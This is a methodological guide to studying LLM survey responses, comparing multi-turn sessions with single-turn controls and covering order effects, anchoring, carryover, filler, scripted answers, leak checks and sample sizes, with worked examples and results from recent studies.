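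In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) kept the conversation history to mirror what human participants had experienced. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, first with no other information and again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Either before or after these questions, the models also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

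When the question about surgery rates came first, Claude was 100% certain about who the doctor was in all 210 sessions. When that question came last, Claude's median answer was 95%. The size of the order effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. In a second study, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order changed the models' answers but not people's.

These figures are rank-biserial correlations, which give the chance that an answer from one order is higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. A small shift can therefore produce a large correlation if a model's answers vary little. Claude's median moved by only 5 percentage points, so its shift was more consistent than people's but not necessarily larger in percentage points.

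*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey experiment to compare 843 Americans with eight open-weight models that played people of various political leanings. Each respondent rated support for an affordable housing project 1/8 mile from home and for another 2 miles away, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 4. When the project was close, support fell by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters in the human sample. The difference was 0.242 points for Qwen 2.5 14B, the only model that met the study's criterion for a match.

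But the order of the two projects changed Qwen's figure by 0.367. For people, the change was about 0.036, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They didn't directly test whether the two changes differed. Half the sessions used each order, so Qwen's overall figure of −0.242 is roughly the average of −0.06 with the near project first and −0.43 with the far project first. That average is closer to the overall human figure than Qwen's result in either order.

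Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are generally more sensitive than people to features such as order. For any particular comparison, the values of m and h for the question being asked matter more than the general answer. Armstrong concludes that order effects can differ between models, releases and system prompts, so a value of m from one study may not hold in the next.

If the human study randomised the question order, the researcher can avoid the problem by comparing the model's single-turn ratings with the ratings from people who got the question first. For Switch, that human baseline is 3.2. This comparison uses only part of the human sample, about half if there are two questions and a sixth if there are six. If everyone got the questions in the same order, only the first question has such a baseline. The researcher can then find m by running the model in both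 formats, but finding h for a later question requires new participants who answer that question first.

### How one person would answer everything

A researcher who simulates a survey respondent wants the answers to be consistent with a single person. Someone who judges Nadia strictly may also judge Victor strictly, and asking about each in a new conversation can lose that connection. A profile such as "a 60-year-old homeowner" restores part of it, as the profiles of Serapio-García and colleagues did for personality. But 60-year-old homeowners differ in how strict they are, so a model may still sample a strict answer about Nadia in one conversation and a lenient answer about Victor in the next. In a session, the model can use its first answer to guide the second.

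SCBO, the forecasting method of Li and colleagues, starts from a person's demographic profile and a few answers the person has already given, called references. It groups the remaining questions by meaning and puts each group in a single prompt as a battery. Li and colleagues tested it on four large social surveys with four models and up to one, two or three references per question, for 48 combinations. Compared with one question per prompt, accuracy rose in 46 of them, and the average distance between the predicted and the actual option fell in all 48. For GPT-4.1 on the World Values Survey, with one reference per question, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.0%. Prompt tokens per question fell by an average of 58%, and predictions were 3.3 to 14 times faster.

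It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's earlier answers, because questions in a battery also share their references. Each prediction can therefore draw on more of the person's real answers than a single-question prompt contains. Grouping the questions at random lowered accuracy more than any other change to the method, but it also made the shared references less relevant. Randomizing the question order lowered accuracy too, but that test also shuffled the references. A fairer baseline would give each single-question prompt all the references its battery shares.

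These results also don't show that the simulated people were coherent. Li and colleagues scored each answer separately, and a method can predict single answers better while making them correlate too strongly. An early mistake also stays in the model's context for the rest of the battery. A researcher who needs realistic relationships between answers should compare the correlations in the simulated data with those in real data.

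Answers also need to vary realistically, and a session doesn't guarantee that. In the housing study, the median variance of Qwen's answers within a group of similar respondents was about a tenth of the human variance. Kang found that a model prompted to act as a survey respondent still gave nearly the same answers every time to 7 of 8 question pairs.

### Formats in between

Some formats remove part of the session context and keep the rest. We can estimate the input tokens for the questionnaire about Nadia and Victor by assuming that the instructions take 50 tokens, each story 40, each question with its scale 25, and each answer with its formatting 5. Each isolated request then takes 50 + 40 + 25 = 115 input tokens, or 690 for all six questions. In a session, the requests grow from 115 input tokens for the first question to 305 for the last.

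| Format | Requests | Input tokens | What can still influence a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn control | 6 | 690 | the question's own wording and order of options |
| One session per scenario | 6 | 870 | earlier questions and answers about the same scenario |
| Session, order of scenarios randomised | 6 | 1,260 | everything earlier, in varying order |
| Session, alternating between scenarios | 6 | 1,340 | everything earlier, with both stories in view from the second question |
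| Session, three filler questions between scenarios | 9 | 2,235 | everything earlier, plus the filler |
| Battery | 1 | 280 | all other questions and any answers already written |

*One session per scenario* rules out across-scenario carryover but not within-scenario anchoring. Questions 1 and 4 have no earlier questions or answers before them, just as in the single-turn control, but the blame and penalty ratings still come after earlier ratings of the same person. This suits a researcher who wants to compare scenarios and doesn't need the three ratings to be independent.

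Randomising the order stops one fixed sequence from favouring a particular question, but averaging the results can hide large differences between orders, as it did with Qwen. Similarly, when Wasson and colleagues averaged choices over both orders and all six sets of scenarios, the resulting ranking of moral principles for three models matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

Randomisation can still provide a single-turn control, as long as the instructions don't mention the questions to come. If the researcher shuffles the two scenarios and the three questions within each, every question comes first in about a sixth of the sessions. In 600 sessions, that gives about 100 answers per question with no earlier exchange in the context.

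*Interleaving* puts other material between related questions. The researcher can alternate between Nadia and Victor, so that no one is rated twice in a row. This may weaken anchoring, since Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent turn had the strongest influence, but it brings carryover into every question after the first. Filler questions avoid that tradeoff. Vitali and Banaji put trivia and unrelated estimates between the two parts of their second study because the human version did. A person may forget some earlier answers during the filler, but a model still receives all of them word for word. Vitali and Banaji had no version without filler, so their study doesn't show whether it helped.

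The differences in input tokens grow with the length of the survey. With 20 scenarios and three questions about each, a single session takes 82,800 input tokens under the same assumptions. One session per scenario takes 8,700, and the single-turn control takes 6,900. For a survey this long, adding a single-turn control to a single session increases the input by only about 8%.

| What the researcher wants to know | Main format | What to add |
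|---|---|---|
| How the model answers one question | Single-turn control | Both orders of any options within the question |
| How it compares with people, some of whom got the question first | Single-turn control | The first answers of those people |
| How it compares with people who all got the question later | Session in the human order | A single-turn control and, if possible, new participants who get the question first |
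| How one person would answer the whole survey | Session or battery of related questions, with a profile | Real answers, to check accuracy, correlations and spread |
| How it answers in a particular application | Session with a history typical of that application | A single-turn control, to measure the effect of the history |

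## Building the single-turn control

A single-turn control should differ from the session only in what comes before the question. Opening a new conversation is easy, so most of the work lies in keeping everything else the same. For the questionnaire about Nadia and Victor, the steps are:

1. Word each question so that it makes sense without the others, and use that wording in both formats.
2. For each question, write a request with the system prompt, the full scenario, the question, its scale and the instruction on how to answer. Leave out all other questions and answers, and the question's number.
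3. Copy the session's settings: model version, temperature, reasoning setting, answer format and maximum reply length.
4. Send each request in a new conversation, as many times as there are sessions. With 50 sessions, six questions take 300 requests in either format.
5. Alternate between the two formats, so that both run over the same hours or days.
6. For every request, save the raw reply, the time, the model version and the number of input and reasoning tokens.

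Setting the reasoning option explicitly in both formats is safest. Seven of the 12 models that Hosseini and colleagues tested can run with or without extended reasoning. By default, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models reason first and the Claude models don't, so a program that sets the option in only one format may compare two model configurations.

A model can reason more in one request than in another even when the settings are identical. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests at its low-effort setting. The saved token counts will show whether a model reasoned more in the session than in the control. If it did, the extra reasoning may be one of the ways the session context affects its answers.

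### Making each question stand alone

Question 5 reads "How much blame does Victor deserve? (same scale as question 2)". In a session this is enough, because Victor's story came with question 4 and the scale with question 2. Alone, the question has neither. The control needs this instead:

> Victor backs his car into the fence he shares with the family next door and breaks two panels. When they ask about it, he says the wind did it.
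>
> How much blame does Victor deserve? Answer with one whole number from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal).

The second paragraph should then replace the original question in the session too, so that both formats describe the scale in the same words. A researcher who is free to design the session can also repeat the story with every question, which makes the last message identical in both formats. By the earlier token estimates, this raises the input for a six-question session from 1,260 to 1,740 tokens. A researcher copying a human study may prefer to show the story once and accept that question 4 and its rating come between the story and question 5.

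Other wording that depends on the session needs similar repairs:

| Wording in the session | Repair, in both formats |
|---|---|
| "this person" | "Victor" |
| "Question 5 of 6" | delete |
| "Now consider a different case." | delete |
| "Given your last answer, how severe a penalty does Victor deserve?" | "How severe a penalty does Victor deserve?" |

The phrase "given your last answer" is also a request for consistency, so deleting it only from the control would mix the effect of that request with the effect of the earlier rating. If the phrase is essential to the study, the question has no single-turn control.

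The kidney study shows how much a survey question can depend on the text around it. Its prompts open with a paragraph saying that patients who don't get the kidney stay on dialysis and will probably die within a year. The model receives that paragraph once, but every control request has to include it, because without it the choice between two patients looks much less serious. The instruction "For Q2–Q5, indicate your agreement" has to be reworded to refer to one statement, and the reply format, which has slots for Q1 to Q5, needs only one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), an earlier study that asked about each pair of patients separately, labeled its one slot "Q".

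Hosseini and colleagues appear, from the published prompts, to have put all the questions about a scenario in one message and asked for all the answers in one reply. Their session was therefore a series of small batteries. Their single-turn control removed the later questions about a scenario as well as the earlier ones, so the difference between the two formats includes the effect of both.

### Why the rest of the wording has to stay

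If a researcher also improves a question's wording while repairing it, the new wording can itself change the answers. That change would then count as part of the format shift, which is the mean answer in the control minus the mean answer in the session.

Hosseini and colleagues measured one such effect by renaming an option in the kidney question. Five models chose the option in 79.3% of trials when it was called "decide randomly". The share was 77.8% for "leave it to chance" and 73.5% for "flip a coin", which mean much the same. It fell to 59.1% for "decline to choose", which has a different meaning.

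Huang's study covers many more wordings. It put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million requests, each in a new conversation. In one part, models rated each course of action, and the versions of a question differed in the length and direction of the rating scale and in whether they asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. For the median configuration, these differences accounted for 90% of the variance across versions of a question, and sampling noise for 10%. The choice among the three phrasings mattered most, while changing a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 scale hardly mattered. Repeating one version more often would reduce only the sampling noise.

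Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models, all now old, 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each version of a question 25 times. In most models, paraphrasing a question changed the answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms. The smallest model reproduced its original distribution of answers exactly in fewer than 5% of cases after a change to the prompt. Some of those mismatches must be due to chance, since two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt can differ.

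If the session data already exist and the original wording can't stand alone, the researcher can run some new sessions with the repaired wording. The difference between the old and new sessions estimates the effect of the repair, provided the model hasn't changed in the meantime.

### The order and labels of the options

Even when a question is asked alone, the order of its answer options can affect the response. If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question about a moral dilemma, the answer can reflect its view, a preference for the word "yes", or a preference for that option's position.

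Huang separated these by asking whether the model approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. Each question had two versions, one listing "yes" first and the other "no." A model with a settled view answers yes to one question and no to the other, so its share of yes answers across both should be 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the share calculated from Huang's figures was 5% with "yes" first and 26% with "no" first. The model mostly answered no to both questions, more often when "no" came last.

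Huang reports the same result on a scale from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes), where the two orders score −0.91 and −0.48. The average is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of position:

word = (−0.91 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.21

These sizes are rough, because all four answers in a matched set were readable in only 43% of this model's sets. But if a researcher ran the session with "yes" first and the control with "no" first, the share of yes answers would be about 21 percentage points higher in the session than in the control, even if the session context had no effect. And if the researcher asked only whether the model approves, its answers would look like firm disapproval of almost everything.

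Even when the words and their order are balanced, a model may still give the affirmative answer more often, whatever the word for it. To test for this, Huang let the letters A and B stand for yes and no, and varied which letter meant which. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had seemed nearly unbiased, with 46% yes answers when "yes" came first. With letters, it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". But when Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two questions about opposite courses of action, the share fell to between 53% and 57%, depending on the labels, which isn't clearly different from 50%.

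The direction of these effects varies too. All nine models in the study by Rupprecht and colleagues favoured the last option, and Llama-3.1-8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often after it moved to the end of the list. In Huang's yes/no questions, the larger position effects in Claude models also favoured the last option, but both Gemini models leaned towards the first. A researcher therefore can't correct for position with a standard figure, and has to balance the order in both formats:

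- For yes/no questions, print "yes" first in half the requests. If possible, add a reversed version of the question.
- For ratings, let 1 mean "none" in half the requests and "a great deal" in the other half, then subtract the reversed ratings from 8. Each session should keep one direction throughout, because a reversal halfway gives the model something new to react to.
- For a choice between two scenarios, show both orders, as Wasson and colleagues did. In their prompt the first scenario is always "Situation 1", so swapping the scenarios balances position and label together but can't show which of the two mattered.

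Balancing the option order removes a position effect from the comparison if the effect is equally large in both formats. If the session context makes the model choose the last option more often, that difference will remain and is part of the format shift.

### Repeats, refusals and unreadable answers

Published studies have asked each question in each condition 10 times (Hosseini and colleagues), 25 times (Rupprecht and colleagues) or 30 times (*Who Gets the Kidney?*). The number needed depends on how much the answers vary and how small a shift the researcher wants to detect. In Huang's rating questions, 40% of the prompts sent more than once got the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1.

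Some replies will contain no rating, and discarding them can create an apparent format shift. Suppose 100 answers in the session average 5.0. In the control, the model refuses 10 times and its other 90 answers average 5.2, so the shift appears to be +0.2. If the 10 missing ratings had all been 3, the control average would be 4.98 and the shift would almost disappear. A researcher should report the number of refusals for each question in each format, and check whether the result holds under plausible values for the missing answers.

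Refusals can depend on settings that seem unrelated to the question. With reasoning off or at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests about two veterinary dilemmas. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none of them.

Unreadable answers are often the fault of the program that reads them. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 gave 6,912 answers to Huang's approve/oppose questions, and a strict version of the program failed on 2,400. All but one of those contained a clear answer, with a full stop inside the formatting marks. The share of readable answers ranged from 44% to 78% depending on the verb and the order of the options, so the losses weren't random. The measured yes/no bias was −0.18 with the strict program and −0.13 with a more tolerant one.

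The model may write its answers differently in the two formats, which could easily affect a comparison between them. In a session, the model can imitate its own earlier answers, so if those are bare digits, the next one may be too. The first answer in a new conversation may include an explanation. The same program should extract the answers in both formats, and someone should check its output by hand on a sample from each. Rupprecht and colleagues did such a check and chose a set of text-matching rules that got every answer in the sample right. Language models used for the same job got between 77% and 97.5% right.

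If a reply is unreadable, the program can send the same request again, using the same retry rule in both formats. It shouldn't add a message such as "Please answer with a number", because the control would then contain an earlier exchange.

### Running both formats together

A model's answers can change even when its version number doesn't. Huang compared answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in June and August 2026, about seven weeks apart, under the same model name and with reasoning off. One measure of the option-order effect fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, though the estimate of the fall is imprecise because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions. The approve/oppose bias stayed at −0.273, and the model began refusing the veterinary dilemmas. Anthropic keeps a model's weights fixed under a given name, but it can change the software around the model, including the safety filters.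 Huang couldn't tell which change was responsible.

A researcher who ran the session in June and the control in August could mistake a change in the model's answers over time for an effect of the format. Alternating between the formats prevents this. Huang's main study ran the question forms one after another, so it had too few matched early and late answers to check for drift within the run. Huang recommends mixing the forms over time.

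If the session data are old, the researcher should repeat some of the sessions alongside the control, but should not expect exact agreement. When Huang resent identical prompts, 98.8% of Sonnet 4.5's answers were the same after two weeks, but only 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's were the same after 3 to 14 days, probably because Luna's answers vary more from one request to the next.

### Leaks and how to find them

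A control leaks if material from outside the current question gets into the input. The most common routes leave different traces:

| Fault | What enters the input | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory in a consumer app | details from earlier chats | replies mention an earlier scenario |
| Reused conversation | all earlier exchanges | input tokens rise from one request to the next |
| System prompt that mentions a series | the fact that there are other questions | visible in the prompt itself |
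| Battery mistaken for a control | the other questions and the answers already written | one reply contains several ratings |
| Command-line coding client | long instructions and descriptions of tools | far more input tokens than the prompt accounts for |

Someone who adapts a session program can easily reuse a conversation by mistake. With OpenAI's interface, a request that includes the identifier of an earlier reply or a stored conversation brings back the earlier exchanges, as a contributor explains in *Responses API*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A program that still includes either identifier is running a session, even if the researcher's code sends only one question.

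A system prompt such as "You will answer a series of questions about wrongdoing" tells the model in the control that it is taking a questionnaire, which may be enough to change its answers. Deleting the sentence only from the control would make the system prompts differ, so the researcher should delete it from both formats. The multi-question session can run without it because the model will still receive each question.

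Command-line clients are programs for using a model from a terminal, mostly to write software. Huang found that Anthropic's client, by default, added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and 30 tool descriptions to each survey question. With everything optional switched off, it still added 115 input tokens. Requests sent directly through the programming interface avoid these additions.

Input token counts reveal several of these faults at no extra cost. By the earlier estimates, every control request about Nadia or Victor should take about 115 input tokens, including any the provider reports separately as cached. If the count climbs towards 305 by the sixth question, the program is sending the earlier exchanges. Huang checked the main study's token counts this way and found no sign of text added by the client. The only unexplained difference was a constant 29 tokens in configurations with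 a fixed reasoning budget.

A second check uses a marker word. In a trial run, the researcher adds the sentence "The reference word for this item is marzipan" to the request about Nadia's blame. The next request asks for the reference word from earlier, or "none" if there wasn't one. The answer should be "none" in the control and "marzipan" in the session. The session test is necessary because if the model answers "none" there too, the check can't detect a leak. The researcher should use the same program and account as in the main run, and remove the marker before that run starts.

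Twenty clean results in a row don't rule out an occasional leak. If 14% of requests leaked, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 tries. The marker also can't detect a system prompt that mentions a series. A consumer app may save the fact that a user asks about moral dilemmas without saving an arbitrary word like "marzipan", so a clean result there is weak evidence that its memory is off.

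## Separating anchoring, carryover and other effects of context

Comparing a session with its single-turn control can't show which part of the earlier context changed a rating, because the control removes all of it at once. At question 5, the session input includes Nadia's story, three questions about her with their ratings, and question 4 with its rating. Removing these also shortens the input from about 275 tokens to 115.

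Hosseini and colleagues ran this comparison because anchoring within a scenario and carryover across scenarios could both have affected their kidney sessions. Their control removes both influences, so it can test whether the main findings hold without them. But where the two formats give different answers, the difference could come from anchoring, carryover or the longer input.

### Why correlated answers prove little

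Responsibility and blame ratings can correlate in the session data even without anchoring. Suppose one model gives Victor 6 for responsibility and 6 for blame in separate conversations, and a more lenient model gives him 3 and 3. Pooling the two models produces a strong correlation, although neither model saw one of its answers while giving the other. Pooling personas that differ in strictness, or scenarios that differ in gravity, has the same effect. The correlation is evidence of influence only if it is stronger in the session than in the control, across the same models, personas and scenarios.

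As with Cronbach's alpha, the exception is repeated sessions with one model and identical wording, where any correlation has to come from the session context. The source could be the earlier digit, or the reasoning behind it if the session keeps that reasoning in the input. Finding no correlation is much less informative. If the model answers 6 to question 4 in every session, that 6 may raise every blame rating by a point, but no correlation will appear because the 6 never varies. To detect such an effect, the researcher has to vary the answer to question 4.

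### Adding one thing at a time

The solution is to add parts of the session context separately and ask question 5 after each addition. Every condition in this table includes the instructions and Victor's story. The means are invented.

| Condition | What else comes before question 5 | Mean blame |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated question | nothing | 5.0 |
| Isolated question, repeated | nothing | 5.1 |
| Masked answer | question 4, with "xx" in place of the rating | 5.2 |
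| One session per scenario | question 4 and the model's rating | 5.7 |
| Low scripted answer | question 4 and a rating of 2 | 4.5 |
| High scripted answer | question 4 and a rating of 7 | 6.0 |
| Filler | unrelated text as long as Nadia's part, then question 4 and the model's rating | 5.6 |
| Full session, fixed order | Nadia's part, then question 4 and the model's rating | 5.3 |
| Full session, random order | as in the fixed order, but Nadia's part comes after Victor's in half the sessions | 5.5 |

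Subtracting one mean from another then gives an estimate of each effect:

| Subtraction | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated − isolated | +0.1 | Noise floor |
| One session per scenario − isolated | +0.7 | Question 4 and its rating together |
| Masked − isolated | +0.2 | Being asked question 4 |
| High scripted − low scripted | +1.5 | The rating itself, over five points of the scale (within-scenario anchoring) |
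| Filler − one session per scenario | −0.1 | A longer input |
| Full session, fixed order − filler | −0.3 | Nadia's part, apart from its length (across-scenario carryover) |
| Nadia first − Victor first, within the random-order sessions | −0.4 | Nadia's part, including its length |
| Isolated − full session, fixed order | −0.3 | Format shift |

The format shift is small here because two influences partly cancel. The exchange about Victor's responsibility raises his blame rating by 0.7, and the one about Nadia's part lowers it by 0.4.

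The random-order sessions are especially useful because, when Victor comes first, the model answers question 5 before it has received anything about Nadia. Its input is then the same as when each scenario has its own session, but only if the instructions don't mention a second story.

There is some experimental evidence that masking a model's earlier answer makes the model more likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and then let it reconsider. The transcript either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Most of the second prompts also included advice from a fictitious other model. Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was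 shown. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

Gemma 3 is an old model, and these questions had correct answers, unlike questions about blame. The masking prompt also told the model that "xx" had replaced its answer, and any reaction to that odd message would be part of the measured difference.

### The noise floor

Repeating the isolated question shows how much two means can differ when nothing has changed. In the example, this noise floor is 0.1, so the −0.1 difference for a longer input could easily be due to chance.

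*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared the effect of question order with the variation between repeated runs. A model playing 1,144 Korean respondents answered a media survey, given as a battery, three times in a fixed order and then in random order. Two fixed-order runs differed by up to 2.8 percentage points on any question. Four of the five shifts under random order were larger than that. The fifth, in the use of metaverse services, was statistically significant but no larger than the differences between repeated runs, so the study doesn't treat it as clearly distinct from that variation.

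Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, built repetition into a study of confidence. The question was whether a model becomes more or less confident as it elaborates on its own answer. There were three conditions:

- a single-turn baseline, with each question asked once in a new conversation
- a continuing conversation, with four neutral follow-ups such as a request for more detail
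- an independent repetition control, with the same question asked in five separate new conversations

Without the repetition control, any change between the first and fifth answers in the continuing conversation would look like an effect of the history. The table gives the average change in stated confidence, in percentage points.

| Model | Continuing conversation | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|
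| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Only Claude's results differed significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.036), and this is weak evidence. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the continuing conversations, five each on facts, technical problems and open-ended topics. Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points on the open-ended questions and barely changed on the others, so nearly all of the effect comes from five questions. The conditions also differ in both their history and their last prompt, which is a follow-up in the continuing conversation and the original question in the repetition control.

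The repetition control is more informative about calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For Gemini this error fell from 0.327 in the first new conversation to 0.005 in the second, and it stayed near zero. The second conversation contained nothing from the first, so the model could not have improved with practice. Sampling, scoring or some change between the runs must have produced the fall, although Harshavardhan reads it as a natural improvement that a continuing conversation prevents. Between the first and fifth new conversations, the same error fell by 0.180 for Claude and 0.210 for GPT-5.2. Because the error changed this much without any conversation history, GPT-5.2's rise of 0.274 in the continuing conversation is hard to interpret.

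### Choosing the filler

Filler should match the length of the earlier material without its content. Nadia's part takes about 130 tokens, so a short paragraph about tides and three factual questions with answers would work. The answers should be words, because the model may copy digits between 1 and 7. A researcher who wants to test for copying can use such digits instead.

Whitespace is a poor substitute for text as padding because it can lower accuracy much more. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice knowledge questions with 4,096 tokens of padding. The model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% when the researchers hid that text from the model but kept its positions, and 36.0% with visible whitespace. Whitespace did not lower accuracy at 2,048 tokens, so the problem matters mainly for long surveys.

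Ordinary prose can also shift a model's answers, even in small amounts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital, with or without 128 tokens about biology in between. In the larger models of the Pythia research family, the biology text made the false answer more common, by up to 64 percentage points. Other families showed no consistent effect. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) put 50 factual questions and answers before code-review questions. This shifted the share of one verdict by 18 points in Llama 3.2 3B and by a statistically insignificant 5 points in GPT-4.1 Nano. A history of balanced verdicts shifted it by 45 and 30 points, respectively.

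A researcher can't tell in advance which of these cases applies to a new model, so running two unrelated fillers is a reasonable precaution. If the mean responses differ between them, the filler's content matters and neither filler isolates the effect of length.

### Scripting the earlier answer

Scripted answers are the most direct test of anchoring, because the researcher decides what the earlier rating was. Kang describes a procedure for two yes/no questions:

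1. Ask the first question and record the probability of each answer.
2. Make one copy of the conversation for each possible answer and put that answer in the model's turn.
3. Ask the second question in every copy.
4. Repeat with the questions in the opposite order.

This covers answers that the model would rarely give by itself, and weighting by the probabilities from step 1 recovers what would happen in a real session. The same arithmetic works for ratings. If P(a) is the share of sessions in which the model rates Victor's responsibility at a, and m(a) is the mean blame rating after a scripted a, then

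mean blame in the session = Σ P(a) · m(a)

Suppose the model answers question 4 with a 5 in 25% of sessions, a 6 in 50% and a 7 in 25%, and the mean blame ratings after those answers are 5.4, 5.7 and 6.0. The formula gives 5.7, which matches the mean from one session per scenario. A gap larger than the noise floor would mean that the scripted transcripts differ from real ones in some other way, perhaps by lacking the model's reasoning or formatting the digit differently.

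Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models sometimes recognise earlier turns that they didn't write, or drift back towards their usual answer. If the scripted answer is a bare digit that the model often gives anyway, the transcript is identical to a real one, so there is nothing to recognise. But a 2 for Victor's responsibility is an unnatural answer that the model might recognise as not its own, so it is worth also reporting the contrast between two natural answers. In the example, going from 5 to 7 raises blame by 0.6, which is 0.3 per point, the same rate as going from 2 to 7. If the unnatural 2 had a much larger or smaller effect per point, the researcher should trust the natural pair.

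The scripted rating belongs in the model's own turn, even though it would be simpler to write "You gave Victor a 7 for responsibility" in the question. Kang warns against merging the exchange into a single user message because this changes the roles in the conversation, and therefore the probabilities being measured. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

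That study tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, then gave them a sentence containing a wrong answer. In one version, a single message quoted the model's earlier answer, followed by the false sentence and the question. In the other, the earlier question and answer appeared in the transcript as real turns, and the false sentence came in a new message. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

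| Model | Told what it said | Real earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 72.5% |

When given only the wrong sentence, with no mention of an earlier answer, Claude adopted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. An actual earlier turn therefore had a clear effect on GPT-5.5, while a reminder in the user's message had almost none. The gap was wider for well-known facts, at 98.7% against 71.0%.

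The comparison is imperfect because the version with real turns also contained the words "New source disagrees", which could by themselves make a model more cautious. In that version, DeepSeek gave neither the original nor the wrong answer in a quarter of its replies, so its fall isn't all due to sticking with its earlier answer. Even so, the two ways of presenting an earlier answer aren't interchangeable, and the Gemini and Llama results show that a correction worked out for one model won't fit another.

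### Why the effects may not add up

In the example, question 4 and its rating add 0.7 to the mean, the longer input subtracts 0.1, and carryover subtracts 0.3. These changes sum to 0.3, the difference between the full session and the isolated question. Because each step starts from the mean where the last one ended, the steps would sum to the total difference whatever their sizes, so the match is not evidence that the influences are independent.

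Testing for independence takes one more condition, in which Nadia's part comes before question 5 but question 4 is missing. Suppose its mean is 4.3:

| | Without question 4 | After question 4 and its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Without Nadia's part | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| After Nadia's part | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Now question 4 raises blame by 0.7 if the model hasn't read about Nadia and by 1.0 if it has. Nadia's part lowers blame by 0.7 without question 4 and by 0.4 with it. The effect of anchoring therefore depends on whether the model has read Nadia's part, and a researcher should report both figures. One ordinary reason for such an interaction is that a scale ending at 7 leaves little room for a second increase. Another is that Nadia's part may also lower Victor's responsibility rating, which then lowers his blame rating, so some of the carryover reaches question 5 through the anchor.

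Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, built up conversations step by step in this way, though they measured accuracy on practical tasks, not survey ratings. Eight models solved an average of 91.7% of 414 tasks when a single message contained the whole task. Spreading the information over several turns lowered this to 55.4%, and adding two neutral clarifications lowered it to 51.0%. When the user instead proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy was 47.4%. The 4.4-point drop after the clarifications may reflect the extra conversation, and the further 3.6-point drop may reflect the withdrawn proposal.

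Claude Sonnet 5's results on programming tasks show how subtracting a neutral condition can mislead. The model solved 88% of the tasks without any extra exchange, 58% with the neutral clarifications and 81% with the withdrawn proposal. Subtracting the neutral condition would wrongly suggest that proposing and withdrawing a change improves accuracy by 23 points. The neutral exchange itself lowered accuracy by 30 points, an effect the other exchange didn't share. Filler in a survey can cause the same problem, so the comparison with no filler should always be reported alongside the comparison with filler.

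### The smallest design worth running

A tight budget doesn't allow for nine conditions. For the questionnaire about Nadia and Victor, three sets of requests cover the most important contrasts:

| What to run | Requests |
|---|---|
| Each of the six questions alone, 100 times | 600 |
| 200 full sessions, half with Nadia first and half with Victor first | 1,200 |
| One later question after a high and a low scripted answer, 100 times each | 200 |

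The isolated questions provide the control, and comparing the first 50 answers with the last 50 gives a noise floor without extra requests. Because each half has only 50 answers, the halves will typically differ by about 1.4 times as much as two full runs would. The sessions provide the format shift. Those that start with Victor also serve as one session per scenario for him, and those that start with Nadia do the same for her. The first question in each session has the same input as in the control, so its two means should agree. If they don't, the setup has a leak or some other fault, and the researcher can find it before drawing any conclusions.

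The scripted pair should use a question where anchoring would matter for the study's conclusions and where the model's answers vary. If a question gets the same rating every time, a moderate influence may not show in the ratings. Ten isolated replies per question in a pilot are enough to spot such questions.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two means of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.14. The carryover of −0.4 in the example would then be distinguishable from noise, but the effect of length would not. With 25 sessions in each order, the standard error would be 0.28, and the carryover could be mistaken for noise. If the budget is limited, it is better to drop questions than repeats.

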